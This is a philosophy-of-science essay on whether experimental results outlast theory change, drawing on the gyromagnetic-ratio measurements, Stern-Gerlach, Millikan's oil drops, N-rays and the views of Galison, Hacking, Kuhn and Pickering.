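LIGO is a greatly enlarged version of an interferometer that Albert Michelson built in 1881 to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. Most physicists gave up the ether after Einstein published special relativity in 1905, but they kept the interferometer. Galison thinks theories and instruments often change at different times like this, and that this explains why physics remains a coherent discipline when physicists replace one of its main theories.

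### Three pictures of scientific change

In *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor*, Galison (1988) contrasts his account with two older ones. One is the positivists' view that science rests on a stock of observations that only grows. Rudolf Carnap, one of their leaders, hoped to build every scientific concept out of reports of immediate experience, such as "here now pointer at 5". On this view, theories organize the reports, and scientists can replace a theory without losing any reports.

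Kuhn, Feyerabend and other critics of positivism treated theory, rather than observation, as the foundation of science. They held that scientists who abandon a theory also break with the old observations, and that little carries over to the new science.

The philosophers Carl Hempel and Imre Lakatos gave different histories of the hydrogen lines. Hempel described steady progress from fact to theory, from Anders Ångström's measurements through Balmer's formula to Bohr's explanation. Lakatos, who put theory at the center of science, thought that without Balmer, theorists would have deduced the formula anyway, with hardly any delay to physics. His view is hard to reconcile with Bohr's recollection that everything became clear once he saw Balmer's formula.

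Galison objects that both pictures rest all of science on a single layer. He proposes three layers, theory, experiment and instruments, each with its own traditions. Theorists and experimenters take different courses in graduate school and then serve different apprenticeships. Instrument makers have their own journals and exchange designs, and the same instrument may be used in experiments on unrelated questions. A break in one layer need not coincide with a break in another. Galison compares the layers to a brick wall, in which masons stagger the joints because a wall with aligned joints would split along them.

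The layers also connect only at some points. The discovery of high-temperature superconductors, for example, conflicted with accepted theory but still relied on the established tests for superconductivity. Theory can also develop apart from experiment. In the 1980s string theorists worked closely with mathematicians although they had no clear prospect of a laboratory test. Galison concludes that the stability of science may owe more to its disunity than to any unity philosophers have tried to impose on it.

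Galison does not claim that experiment and instruments are free of theory, and he admits that the wall is a poor picture of how the layers affect one another. A single case in which experiment continued through a change of theory refutes the claim that theory and experiment always change at the same time. But Galison allows that they sometimes do, so it is hard to say what historical evidence would count against his account. The wall also explains only how a result can survive a change of theory, not whether scientists are justified in keeping it.

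### Deciding that an experiment is over

Einstein once joked that nobody believes a theory except its author, while everybody believes an experiment except the person who did it. Galison (1983), in *Part I. How Experiments End*, the doctoral thesis behind his 1987 book, treats the experimenter's doubt as a real problem. Her conclusion holds only if nothing else disturbed the apparatus, and she can't check every possible disturbance, so eventually she has to decide to stop. If her result is correct, later readers may think she simply saw what was there, so Galison chose cases in which physicists had at some point accepted a result that later turned out to be wrong.

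The decision is not arbitrary, because several things limit what an experimenter can accept. Hacking (1990), in a review of the book, describes three levels of constraint:

- Long-term constraints include general views about what the world could be like. They also include traditions of instrument making, which determine what kind of result physicists will consider relevant.
- Middle-term constraints include theoretical assumptions that physicists build into a particular apparatus. The muon trigger that ruled out weak neutral currents is an example.
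- Short-term constraints include the routine principles by which physicists select data. At CERN, groups stood around a table and stamped "IN" or "OUT" on candidate events, a skill that they learned by apprenticeship.

Theory can influence an experiment at each level, but so can habits and skills that depend little on high-level theory. Galison's first case shows how an exact numerical prediction from theory can affect an experimenter's work.

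### The gyromagnetic ratio

By the early twentieth century physicists suspected that the currents Ampère had attributed to magnets were electrons circling inside atoms, and the idea had a consequence they could measure. Suppose an electron of mass m and charge e moves in a circle of radius r at angular speed ω. Its angular momentum is

L = mωr².

It goes around ω/2π times a second, so it amounts to a current of eω/2π around an area of πr². The strength of the resulting magnet, called its magnetic moment, is the product of the two:

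M = eωr²/2.

Dividing gives L/M = 2m/e, whatever the size or speed of the orbit. Physicists now write the measured ratio as

L/M = (2m/e) × (1/g),

so orbiting electrons should give g = 1. If g is 2, the same amount of magnetism comes with only half as much rotation.

Galison (1982), in *Theoretical Predispositions in Experimental Physics*, describes how Einstein and de Haas measured the ratio in Berlin in 1915. They hung a thin iron cylinder from a fiber inside a coil. Reversing the current reversed the cylinder's magnetization and the angular momentum of its electrons, so the cylinder turned slightly to compensate. Einstein and de Haas alternated the current at the cylinder's natural frequency so that the small turns would build up, and watched a beam of light that a mirror on the cylinder reflected onto a scale. Their theory implied a ratio of 1.13 × 10⁻⁷ in their units. They found 1.11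 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to g = 1.02, and estimated their error at 10 percent.

They had rejected an earlier run that gave about 1.45, because the magnetization had not reversed quickly enough. From the final run they dropped three deflections as too small to measure accurately, which lowered g by about 5 percent. But these choices do not explain why they missed a value near 2. They had calculated the field of the coil and estimated the magnetization of the iron without measuring either. By Galison's figures, the earth's magnetic field would have twisted a cylinder 1 percent out of line with the coil about 2,000 times as hard as the effect they were looking for. They used large coils to cancel the earth's field, but even a small remainder could also have affected the result.

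Samuel Barnett, an American physicist interested in the earth's magnetism, was studying the reverse effect. He spun an iron rod and measured the resulting magnetism. The table gives the main results of both methods, with Barnett's converted to values of g.

| Published | Experimenter | g |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 | Barnett | 2.3 |
| 1915 | Einstein and de Haas | 1.02 ± 0.10 |
| 1916 | De Haas | 1.2 |
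| 1917 | Barnett | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| 1918 | Stewart | 1.96 ± 0.15 |
| 1919 | Beck | 1.88 |
| 1920 | Arvidsson | 2.12 |
| 1922 | Chattock and Bates | 1.97 |
| 1923 | De Haas (measured in 1921) | 1.54 and 1.08 |
| 1923 | Sucksmith and Bates | 1.99 ± 0.024 |
| 1925 | Barnett | 1.89 ± 0.04 |
| 1931 | Barnett | 1.929 ± 0.006 |
| 1962 | Scott | 1.919 ± 0.002 |

The later values are slightly below 2 because iron's magnetism comes mostly from the electrons' spin, for which g is about 2, and to a small extent from their orbital motion.

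Barnett's first value in the table was closer to the modern one than Einstein and de Haas's was. According to the Einstein Papers Project, Einstein and de Haas acknowledged his work in the fall of 1915 but did not comment on the disagreement. Barnett then obtained values between 1.1 and 1.4 with a new instrument, and in 1917 he changed his mind and took them as confirmation that g was 1. He later blamed a systematic error, one that shifts all the readings in the same direction.

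For a while, then, two quite different methods agreed on a wrong value. This is a reason for caution about Hacking's argument from agreement between instruments. The two methods had largely different physical causes of error, but the people using them shared an expectation about the answer. If experimenters look harder for mistakes when they get an unexpected number, their results may agree for that reason alone.

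Kuhn had offered another explanation of how theory affects measurements. New theories often concern effects at the limit of what instruments can detect, so the readings scatter widely, and a physicist can find support in them for more than one theory. Galison replies that this does not fit the gyromagnetic case. Random errors would have scattered the readings widely, but the systematic errors in this case shifted the average and left the readings close together. Einstein and de Haas's error range did not come near 2, and Scott's value exceeds theirs by about nine times their stated error. Einstein and de Haas had read the scale correctly, but they stopped correcting for disturbances when they reached the number they expected, which Galison calls a natural "stopping place".

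Other physicists with the same expectation got a different answer. Emil Beck, working in Zurich, accepted the theory of orbiting electrons and expected the method to give a good measurement of the electron's charge-to-mass ratio. He measured the coil's field and the iron's magnetization, which Einstein and de Haas had only calculated or estimated. He found about half the effect he expected, rechecked every possible source of error, and published the result. John Quincy Stewart at Princeton and Gustaf Arvidsson in Uppsala also found values close to 2.

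Einstein admired Beck's work but was slow to give up the old value. The Einstein Papers Project's *Introduction to Volume 12* records that in 1921 he advised "great caution" in interpreting a further set of measurements. De Haas's last attempt, in July 1921, gave 1.08. In 1922 Einstein still considered the number uncertain.

No accepted theory yet explained a value of 2. Stewart suggested that positive charges were circling in the opposite direction. Barnett turned to an older model of the electron as a spinning charged sphere, and later connected his result with puzzling features of atomic spectra. George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit did not propose that electrons have spin until 1925, and Dirac derived a g of 2 from his relativistic quantum theory in 1928. As in Galison's wall, theory, experiment and instruments changed at different times. Experimenters settled on a value near 2 before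 the theory that explained it existed, and they used much the same kinds of apparatus while physicists moved from classical electromagnetism through Bohr's early quantum theory to quantum mechanics.

The case also supports part of what Kuhn and Feyerabend claimed. Theory affected a published number, and the experimenters' error estimate did not reflect this. But theory did not determine what later experimenters found. Franklin emphasizes that physicists repeated the measurement because it was important, and that they ended with a value that contradicted their expectations. The correction therefore depended on other people thinking the measurement was worth repeating, and hardly anyone thought that about Cox's left–right difference. This suggests that a prediction can mislead one laboratory much more easily than a series of them, and that a single measurement that matches the prediction deserves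 less trust than its stated error implies.

Doing without a prediction would not have helped. In 1861 Maxwell built an apparatus to find out whether an electric current carries momentum, as water flowing in a pipe does. If it did, a spinning coil should have tilted. He saw no tilt, even with an iron core in the coil, and treated the result as evidence against the effect. De Haas and Geertruida de Haas-Lorentz calculated in 1915 that the tilt would have been only about 0.00013 radians. Maxwell's test was not severe in Mayo's sense, because it had little chance of showing a tilt that small, and he couldn't have known this without a model of the electron.

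### The muon

Theory influenced a measured value in the gyromagnetic case, and in the discovery of the muon it influenced which observations physicists thought they had to explain. In the 1930s, physicists studying cosmic rays (fast particles from space and the particles they produce in the atmosphere) found that some particles set off showers of others when they hit a metal plate, while others passed through a lot of metal without doing so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, physicists at first thought that they understood the penetrating particles and that the showers needed explaining.

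J. Robert Oppenheimer and Franklin Carlson reversed this view with a calculation from quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and charged particles. A fast electron in matter gives off high-energy photons, which turn into pairs of electrons and positrons, which give off more photons, and so on. Electrons should therefore produce showers, and the penetrating particles now needed an explanation. In 1937 two American groups gave evidence that the penetrating particles were a new kind, now called muons, with a mass between those of the electron and the proton. The muon is about 207 times as heavy as the electron, and the energy a fast particle loses by radiation falls with the square of its mass. A muon therefore radiates about 1/43,000 as much energy as an electron of the same energy.

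Before this, some physicists had suspected that quantum electrodynamics fails at high energies, because particles they took for electrons didn't lose energy as the theory predicted. This is Duhem's problem again, since the false prediction followed from the theory together with the assumption that the particles were electrons, and the assumption was at fault. After the change, physicists kept the measurements of energy loss but stopped describing them as measurements on electrons. So the case supports Galison's claim that experiment continues through a change in theoretical interpretation, but only if experimenters can state their results without saying which particle they have found.

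### Pictures and counts

Galison's 1997 book *Image and Logic* extends the argument to the instruments of particle physics. Galison, in *What can particle physicists count on?*, outlines the book by starting from the devices themselves and not from theories or famous experiments. Physicists took the cloud chamber from weather research, for example, and used X-ray film to record cosmic rays. He finds two traditions that lasted through many changes of theory:

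- In the image tradition, physicists photograph the tracks of particles in cloud chambers, bubble chambers and photographic emulsions. They get a lot of detail about each event, and may accept a discovery on the basis of one exceptionally clear picture, called a "golden event".
- In the logic tradition, they use electronic detectors such as Geiger counters and spark chambers. They learn less about each event but record many more, and argue from an excess over the number they would expect from background processes.

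If Galison is right, the two groups disagree about what counts as good evidence even when they agree about theory. Instrument traditions would then be independent of theory in a strong sense. Kent Staley objected in 1999 that the difference is not so deep, because physicists in both traditions use "the same statistical form of argument" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), even for a discovery based on a single golden event.

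Carl Anderson's discovery of the positron is a good test. In 1932 he photographed a track that crossed a lead plate in a cloud chamber. The particle lost energy in the plate, so the side where the track curved more tightly showed which way it was going. Its direction and its curve in the magnetic field showed that its charge was positive, and the track was much too long for a proton with that curvature. But the picture might have shown two unrelated electrons whose tracks happened to meet at the plate. Anderson rejected this because tracks with such a curve appeared in only about one exposure in 500. If they appeared independently at that rate, two would appear together in about two exposures in a million, and they would also have to line up at the plate.

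A physicist who uses electronic counters similarly asks how likely she would be to see an excess of events if there were no new effect, as the Harvard group did with its muonless events.

Staley is therefore right about the logic of Anderson's argument. Galison replies in effect that physicists in the image tradition could use statistics but seldom needed to, while those who worked with counters could not make a case without them. This seems true of how they worked and persuaded one another. A physicist examining a photograph can often rule out a background process from the shape of a track, without calculating a probability. But she is convinced only because she thinks the background would hardly ever produce a track like it. The two traditions support the claim that skills and habits of judgment have their own history more than the claim that physicists have two separate standards of evidence.

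### Readings that outlast their interpretation

Ackermann, who remarked that an instrument will still read 2 after a change of theory, thinks instruments contribute even more to the stability of science. He accepts that they embody theories, since otherwise nobody would know what their readings mean, but he holds that an instrument used skillfully has a fixed relation to the world. The gyromagnetic experiments fit this description fairly well. Magnetizing a rod still made it turn after physicists stopped taking the turning as a sign of electrons in orbit and began taking it as a sign mostly of spin.

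Franklin points out that this does not show why anyone should believe the reading, because an instrument can be wrong in the same way every time. If Einstein and de Haas had left their apparatus unchanged, it might have kept giving a value near 1 throughout the development of quantum mechanics. Physicists got a better value by changing the instrument and measuring things their predecessors had only calculated. Franklin also notes that Ackermann is mainly considering changes in the theory of the phenomenon. A change in the theory of the apparatus is more serious, because it may give physicists a reason to correct the number they infer from a reading, even if the reading itself stays the same.

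In modern physics, it is also less clear what the reading is. Einstein and de Haas could watch a spot of light on a scale. In a large experiment, as Hacking observes, computers process the signals before anyone interprets them, and this changes what physicists count as data. If a program uses a theory to decide which signals belong to the same particle, a change in that theory can change the data. Ackermann's claim then applies most securely to the stored electronic signals, but physicists can learn very little about nature from those signals alone.

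Hacking sees a further limit in the size of the machines. An experimenter with a benchtop apparatus can alter any part of it when she changes her mind about how it works. Soon after his work with Einstein, for example, de Haas wound the coil directly onto the hanging cylinder to keep the two in line. A large laboratory invests so much in its equipment that the design largely determines in advance what kinds of data physicists can get. Hacking concludes that big science builds in certain conceptions of the world and is almost "revolution-proof", which he admits is a bolder statement than Galison's own.

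It can be hard to tell why an instrument outlasts a change of theory. Physicists may keep a machine because its results are good, or because they cannot afford another and the data it records give them little reason to want one. Stewart, Beck and Arvidsson corrected the measured value of the gyromagnetic ratio within five years because each could build his own apparatus. At the Large Hadron Collider, physicists can compare results from ATLAS and CMS, whose designs differ, but both detectors record collisions from the same 27-kilometer ring.

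## What survives when a theory is replaced

Ackermann's instrument goes on reading 2 after a change of theory, but people who say that a result has survived usually mean more than that. They may have any of four things in mind:

- The reading is what the instrument shows, such as the position of a spot of light on a scale.
- The effect is what happens whenever someone sets up the apparatus properly. Hacking calls it a phenomenon.
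- The measured value is the number that experimenters calculate from their readings.
- The description states what they think they have found.

Magnetizing an iron rod still makes it turn, but physicists have revised both the accepted value of the gyromagnetic ratio and their account of what rotates inside the rod.

James Bogen and James Woodward drew part of this distinction in 1988, when they separated data, such as the tracks in a detector, from the phenomena that experimenters extract from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued that experimenters can often extract phenomena without using the theory under test. The values and descriptions of an effect need separate treatment, because each can change while the effect stays the same.

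### Silver atoms in a magnetic field

In the early quantum theory of Bohr and Arnold Sommerfeld, an electron can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits. In 1916 Sommerfeld and Peter Debye added that the orbit can sit only at certain angles to a magnetic field, an idea called space quantization. Few physicists took it literally. Friedrich and Herschbach (1998) quote Debye himself telling the experimenter Walther Gerlach that it was just "a timetable for the electrons". Otto Stern, a theorist at Frankfurt, thought the idea was nonsense when he heard of it in 1919, but he saw how to test it.

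An orbiting electron makes an atom a tiny magnet. A magnetic field that is stronger on one side pushes such a magnet sideways with a force that depends on the magnet's angle. In classical physics, the atoms in a beam of silver vapor point in all directions, so the field should spread the beam into one broad band, densest in the middle. If only certain angles are possible, the beam should split.

Stern and Bohr expected two beams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Right Experiment, Wrong Theory* credits Sommerfeld with the same prediction, but Schmidt-Böcking, Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in *The Stern-Gerlach Experiment Revisited*, think he probably expected three, with the third going straight on.

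Gerlach carried out the decisive runs alone in February 1922, after Stern had moved to Rostock. Bauer (2023) translates their joint paper on the runs in *The Stern-Gerlach Experiment*. Silver vapor left a small oven, passed through a tiny hole and then a slit 0.03 to 0.04 millimeters wide, and flew along the sharp edge of a magnet 3.5 centimeters long. The atoms condensed on a glass plate at the end. Even after eight hours, the film of silver was so thin that Gerlach had to develop it like a photograph. He got a single line without the magnetic field, but when the field was on he got two separate bands and no sign of undeflected atoms.

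Gerlach and Stern also calculated how strong a magnet each atom was. If the field changes by G per meter across the beam, an atom of mass m and speed v that travels a distance d along the magnet shifts sideways by

z = μGd² / (2mv²),

where μ is the part of its magnetic moment that lies along the field. Friedrich and Herschbach give a G of about 10 tesla per centimeter and an oven temperature of 1,000 °C, at which silver atoms in the beam typically move at about 540 meters per second. If μ is one Bohr magneton, the moment that the old theory assigned to an electron in the smallest orbit, z comes to about 0.11 millimeters. The two bands should then be about 0.2 millimeters apart, as they were. Gerlach and Stern's own analysis gave one Bohr magneton to within about 10 percent.

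This calculation depends on Newton's second law and on the speeds of atoms in a hot gas, which Stern had already measured with another silver beam. It does not depend on why silver atoms are magnetic. But the agreement with the old theory was impressive, and Gerlach sent Bohr a postcard with a photograph of the bands to tell him that his theory was right.

His explanation was wrong. In the quantum mechanics that physicists developed from 1925, an atom whose orbital angular momentum has the quantum number l splits into 2l + 1 beams. Silver atoms in their lowest state have l = 0 and should form one beam. If l were 1, as Gerlach and Stern had assumed, there should be three. No whole-number value of l gives two beams. The result that had seemed to confirm the old theory was therefore a problem for the new one as well, until physicists added spin. The electron's spin has the quantum number ½,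 which gives 2 × ½ + 1 = 2 beams.

Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit proposed spin to explain atomic spectra and did not mention the silver beam. According to Schmidt-Böcking and colleagues, about four years passed after the experiment before physicists recognized that spin had caused the splitting. Alfred Landé, a former colleague of Gerlach and Stern in Frankfurt, came close to this explanation in 1924. He rejected Bohr's explanation and gave the silver atom half a unit of angular momentum and a g-factor of 2, but he didn't say where the half unit came from.

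The reading and the effect survived all this. The plates show two bands, and anyone who repeats the experiment properly gets two. The measured value survived too, but partly by luck. An electron's magnetic moment is proportional to g times its angular momentum. In the old theory, the orbit has a g of 1 and one unit of angular momentum. In the new theory, the spin has a g of about 2 and half a unit of angular momentum along the field. Since 1 × 1 and 2 × ½ are equal, the measured value fitted both theories, even though the old one was wrong about what was being measured.

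The description is more complicated, because Gerlach and Stern gave more than one. In 1922 they called their result direct evidence of space quantization, which then meant that an atom's axis pointed either along the field or against it. In quantum mechanics the spin never lies exactly along the field, and in the usual picture it makes an angle of about 55 degrees with it (the cosine is ½ / √(½ × 3/2)). Physicists kept the phrase "space quantization" but changed its meaning.

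In 1924 Gerlach and Stern were more careful. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, they wrote that "apart from any theory" silver atoms have only two values of the magnetic moment along the field, equal in size and opposite in direction. Physicists still accept this. The claim does depend on some theory, since it mentions atoms and magnetic moments and relies on the formula for the deflection, but it doesn't mention the electron's orbit.

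Norton recommends this kind of description, which avoids the disputed terms. The case also shows a difficulty with this advice, because in 1922 hardly anyone disputed that the magnetism came from an orbit. Experimenters can avoid the terms people are arguing about, but they can't easily identify the ones a later theory will abandon.

Physicists accepted the effect before they could explain it. Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest calculated that silver atoms would take more than 100 years to line up with the field by giving off radiation, but the atoms passed the magnet in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Stern said in 1961 that he had understood nothing when the result came out, since understanding it required both the new quantum theory and the magnetic electron.

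The old theory did help Stern decide the experiment was worth trying, because he used it to estimate how strong a field he would need. If he had known that l is 0 for silver and had not known about spin, he might never have done it.

### The unit of electric charge

The oil-drop experiments of the American physicist Robert Millikan, which he began in 1909, show an effect surviving although its value changed. Millikan sprayed oil between two metal plates and timed single drops through a microscope. With the plates uncharged, air resistance balances a drop's weight, and the drop falls at a steady speed v₁. In an electric field E, a charged drop can be made to rise at a speed v₂. Its charge is then

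q = 6πηa(v₁ + v₂) / E,

where η is the viscosity of air and a is the drop's radius.

Now and then a drop gained or lost charge, and its rising speed jumped from v₂ to some other speed v₂′. The ratio of the new charge to the old is

q′/q = (v₁ + v₂′) / (v₁ + v₂).

Because viscosity and radius cancel out, Millikan could tell by comparing speeds that charge comes in equal units, without knowing how large a unit was. In 1911 he wrote that he had seen between 1,000 and 2,000 changes of charge, and that every one was a single definite amount or a small multiple of it.

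Millikan needed the viscosity of air to calculate the unit of charge. The drops were too small to measure directly, so he calculated their radius from how fast they fell, which also required the viscosity. The charge he obtained is proportional to the viscosity raised to the power 3/2. In 1917 he gave the unit as 4.774 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units, or 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, with an error of about 0.1 percent. His value was about 0.6 percent below the 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs accepted today, a difference about six times his stated error.

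Physicists discovered the discrepancy with X-rays. They had been measuring X-ray wavelengths by reflecting the rays from crystals, using a spacing between the atoms that they had calculated from Millikan's charge. From 1928 Erik Bäcklin in Uppsala, and then J. A. Bearden in the United States, measured the wavelengths with ruled gratings, whose spacing they could determine separately. The wavelengths were about 0.2 percent longer than expected, so the atoms had to be about 0.2 percent farther apart. Each atom then takes up about 0.6 percent more volume (1.002³ ≈ 1.006), and a given weight of crystal contains about 0.6 percent fewer atoms. Chemists knew how much charge it takes to deposit a given weight of a metal from solution. Dividing this charge among fewer atoms gives a larger unit of charge.

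This did not yet show which method was at fault. In 1932 the Japanese physicist K. Shiba suggested that Millikan's figure for the viscosity of air, which his colleagues in Chicago had measured, was too low. Gunnar Kellström remeasured the viscosity in Uppsala in 1935 and found a higher value. An error of 0.4 percent in the viscosity is enough to explain the difference, since 1.004 raised to the power 3/2 is about 1.006.

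Physicists corrected Millikan's value because a number he needed for his apparatus was wrong. The correction had nothing to do with the replacement of the old quantum theory in the meantime. People who think results are independent of high-level theory can welcome this, but they can't say that measured values are safe from revision. A value depends on every quantity used to calculate it, and most of those quantities have no connection with the theory whose replacement worries philosophers.

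Physicists have also had to qualify the description, because quarks carry one-third or two-thirds of Millikan's unit, so his unit is not the smallest charge. But quarks seem to occur only inside larger particles, and the total charge of anything experimenters can isolate, such as an oil drop, is still a whole number of units.

### An effect that disappeared

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after his university at Nancy. To detect them, he watched a small spark or a faintly glowing screen in a dark room and judged whether it became brighter. Physicists had discovered X-rays and radioactivity only a few years earlier, so another kind of ray seemed plausible. Dozens of scientists, mostly in France, soon said they had seen the effect, but many in other countries tried and saw nothing. Blondlot spread the rays into a spectrum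 with an aluminum prism and published their wavelengths.

The American physicist Robert Wood visited Nancy in 1904. While Blondlot read off the positions of the lines in the spectrum, Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the readings stayed the same. Wood also replaced a steel file, which was supposed to give off N-rays, with a piece of wood, and the observer noticed no difference. Chadwick later used a similar test on Pettersson's assistants. After Wood's report, most physicists outside France were convinced that N-rays did not exist, and within a few years research on them had stopped.

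None of the effects attributed to N-rays survived, and Blondlot's wavelengths were precise values for something that did not exist. Even Ackermann's claim about readings fails here, because it requires an instrument that responds to the same conditions in the same way whatever its user believes. The "instrument" in this case included a person judging a faint light, whose reports depended on what he believed was in front of him.

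Physicists gave up N-rays because of an experimental check, not a change in their theory of radiation, so the case is poor evidence that experimental results don't last, though it is sometimes used that way. Wood secretly removed the prism from the apparatus, and the experimenter still reported the effect. For this test, Wood only had to know whether the prism was in place. The case supports the new experimentalists, since experimenters can reject a result as well as establish one without high-level theory. It also shows that the number of people who report an effect matters little if they all know what they are supposed to see.

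### Different data after a revolution

Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists work in a different world after a revolution, and that even their data can change. One of his examples is John Dalton's atomic theory of the early nineteenth century. Before Dalton, chemists reported that the two oxides of carbon were 56 percent and 72 percent oxygen by weight. Afterward they reported how much oxygen combines with one unit of carbon:

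56/44 ≈ 1.3 and 72/28 ≈ 2.6.

The second number is twice the first, as expected if the second oxide has twice as many oxygen atoms per carbon atom. This ratio is hard to see from the percentages.

Chemists' scales gave the same readings before and after Dalton, and carbon burned in the same way. Dalton's theory changed how chemists described their results, including which numbers they compared. But Kuhn pointed out that many of the older measurements did not fit Dalton's simple ratios, and that chemists improved them partly because they now expected such ratios. So he was right that a new theory can lead scientists to revise their measured values. This is a weaker claim than saying that they work with different data altogether, and Kuhn himself accepted that scientists keep most of their instruments and much of their language after a revolution.

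Hacking replied to Kuhn in a 1988 paper on the stability of the laboratory sciences. Galison, who commented on it at the time, reports that Hacking listed about a dozen elements of an experiment and stressed how far scientists can adjust them. The "topical hypotheses" that connect a general theory with a particular experiment are especially easy to change, while the entities the experiment deals with are much harder. Hacking therefore thought that scientists on either side of a revolution may hold "incommensurable truths about a stable ontology". That is, their statements may have no common measure even though they are about the same things.

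This fits the silver beam fairly well. Bohr in 1922 and a quantum physicist in 1930 disagreed about what an electron does in an atom, and the old orbits have no exact counterpart in the new theory. But both thought that silver atoms contain electrons and that Gerlach had deflected the atoms with a magnet.

It is not clear that entities generally survive when theories change, since physicists gave up the ether. Gross explains in *Reinventing Certainty* that Hacking is a realist only about some unobservable entities, those durable enough to survive most changes of theory. But nobody can test an entity's durability until the theory has changed. Hacking's other test, whether experimenters can use the entity as a tool, is better because they can apply it beforehand. Experimenters can still be mistaken about whether they are manipulating an entity. Blondlot thought he was bending N-rays with a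 prism, and he found out otherwise only because someone removed the prism without telling him.

### What an experiment is evidence for

The philosopher Martin Carrier raised a different objection in *New Experimentalism and the Changing Significance of Experiments* (1998). He holds that an experiment's significance changes with theory, so a history of science centered on equipment leaves out something important.

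The silver beam is a good example. Stern planned the experiment in 1921 to decide between classical physics and quantum theory. Physicists saw the result as confirming Bohr's theory in 1922, and as evidence of spin a few years later. Werner Heisenberg discussed the experiment in his 1927 paper on the uncertainty principle, and the physicist David Bohm made it his main example of quantum measurement in a 1951 textbook. A history of only the ovens, slits and magnets would leave out most of this. Carrier's claim is right about what scientists infer from an effect, but it gives no reason to think that the effect itself changed, since two bands appeared on the plate throughout.

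Alan Chalmers, in his textbook *What Is This Thing Called Science?*, accepts that scientists' stock of experimental results changes as their knowledge grows, and that some results lose their importance. His examples include the atomic weights that chemists measured with great care in the nineteenth century. William Prout had suggested that all atoms are built from hydrogen, in which case their weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine came out at about 35.5, which counted against him. In the early twentieth century Frederick Soddy and others found that atoms of one element can differ in weight. About 76 percent of chlorine atoms weigh 35 units and the rest weigh 37, so the average is

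0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37 ≈ 35.5.

The value was correct, but it was an average over two kinds of atom, so it no longer counted as evidence against Prout's hypothesis in the way chemists had thought. Soddy compared the old measurements to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some partly empty.

Chalmers does not conclude that theory determines what experimenters find, because what happens in an experiment depends on how the world is. A chemist who agreed with Prout could not make the atomic weight of ordinary chlorine 35 by expecting it to be. This is a good answer to Kuhn about effects, and it is compatible with Carrier's point about significance. Hacking goes further in the same direction. His survey of the field, *Philosophers of Experiment* (1988), discusses the idea of distinguishing science by its product, the creation of phenomena, instead of by its method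 or content.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a stronger case for survival than these examples support. It concludes from the silver beam that experimental results do not change when the accepted theory changes, although their interpretation may. This is true if "result" means a well-tested effect. But chemists' measured values did change after Dalton, partly because of his theory. Scientists also often state a result in terms that include an interpretation, as Gerlach and Stern did in 1922.

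### Counting only the survivors

A skeptic can still object that scientists reserve the word "result" for findings that have survived. In 1903 many French physicists would have called N-rays a result, but nobody does now. If scientists stop calling findings results once they are discredited, it is no surprise that results outlast theories.

Some invented numbers show what is right about this. Suppose scientists announce 100 effects, further experiments soon eliminate 30, and a change of theory later eliminates another 2. Someone who looks back and counts only the effects still accepted will find that all 68 survived, while someone who counts all the announced effects will find that 68 out of 100 did. But the new experimentalists' claim concerns the 70 effects that had passed the experimental tests before the theory changed, and 68 of those survived.

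A fair test therefore has to identify the results before the theory changes. Gerlach and Stern's statement of 1924 meets this condition, because they published it a year before Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit proposed spin. Millikan's claim that charge comes in units also meets it, because the claim is older than quantum mechanics. But two cases can't show how often results survive, especially when philosophers chose them because they are famous successes. Passing many tests doesn't guarantee that a result will survive either, as microbiologists learned from the mesosome.

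A stronger version of the objection is that theory can influence which effects scientists accept in the first place. Hacking himself wrote in 1992 that people may in the end count something as a phenomenon "only when the data can be interpreted by theory". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes an example from the philosopher Samuel Schindler. When researchers first surveyed the magnetism of the ocean floor, their instruments recorded zebra-like stripes. The researchers could not interpret the stripes, or separate them satisfactorily from noise, until they had a theory of the sea floor and of the earth's magnetic field. New rock forms along ocean ridges, keeps the direction of the field at that time, and moves slowly outward. Because the field occasionally reverses, the rock forms stripes of opposite magnetism.

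The researchers needed a theory to recognize this effect, but the effect no longer depends on that theory alone. Ships can survey the same stretch of sea again and record the same stripes, and any rival theory of the sea floor would have to explain them. Schindler's example does show that the list of accepted effects depends partly on which theories scientists have had. Some real effects may be missing from it because nobody had a reason to take them seriously, as Cox's difference between left and right was for almost thirty years. Physicists could return to Cox's result because he had published his measurements.

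## Stability from adjusting theory and apparatus to each other

The new experimentalists hold that experimental results last because they have passed tests. In the late 1980s Andrew Pickering, a sociologist trained as a particle physicist, proposed instead that results last because scientists adjust their apparatus and theories until the two fit together.

In Pickering's account an experiment has three parts: the apparatus and the work of running it, the theory of the apparatus, and the theory of the phenomenon. He calls all three "plastic resources", because an experimenter can change any of them. An experiment succeeds when the three support one another.

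In *The Social Construction of What?*, Hacking (1999) compares this mutual adjustment with Duhem's argument about testing. If an astronomer doesn't see what he predicted, Duhem allows him to revise either his theory of the heavens or his theory of the telescope. Pickering adds that the astronomer can also rebuild the telescope. The more an experimenter can change, the easier it is to make theory and observation agree, and the less their agreement may seem to prove.

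### Morpurgo's search for free quarks

Pickering's main example is the Italian physicist Giacomo Morpurgo, who looked for free quarks with a modern version of Millikan's apparatus. He measured the electric force on small pieces of matter between two charged plates. Ordinary matter should carry a whole number of units of charge, while a piece containing a stray quark should be off by a third of a unit. At first Morpurgo's values fit neither pattern and were spread over a continuous range. After some tinkering, he got only whole numbers when he moved the plates farther apart. He analyzed the apparatus again, concluded that it now worked properly, and reported that he had found no fractional charges.

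According to Pickering, Morpurgo was willing to accept whole charges or fractional ones, but not a continuous range. He doubted his early readings because they fitted neither theory. He stopped when the altered apparatus, his new account of how it worked, and one of the two theories agreed.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Franklin replies that Morpurgo had a better reason to doubt the early readings. Experiments since Millikan's had shown that charge comes in whole units. An apparatus that gave a continuous range of charges had failed to reproduce this result, so it was faulty whichever theory Morpurgo preferred. He could use it to look for thirds of a unit only after it had passed this check.

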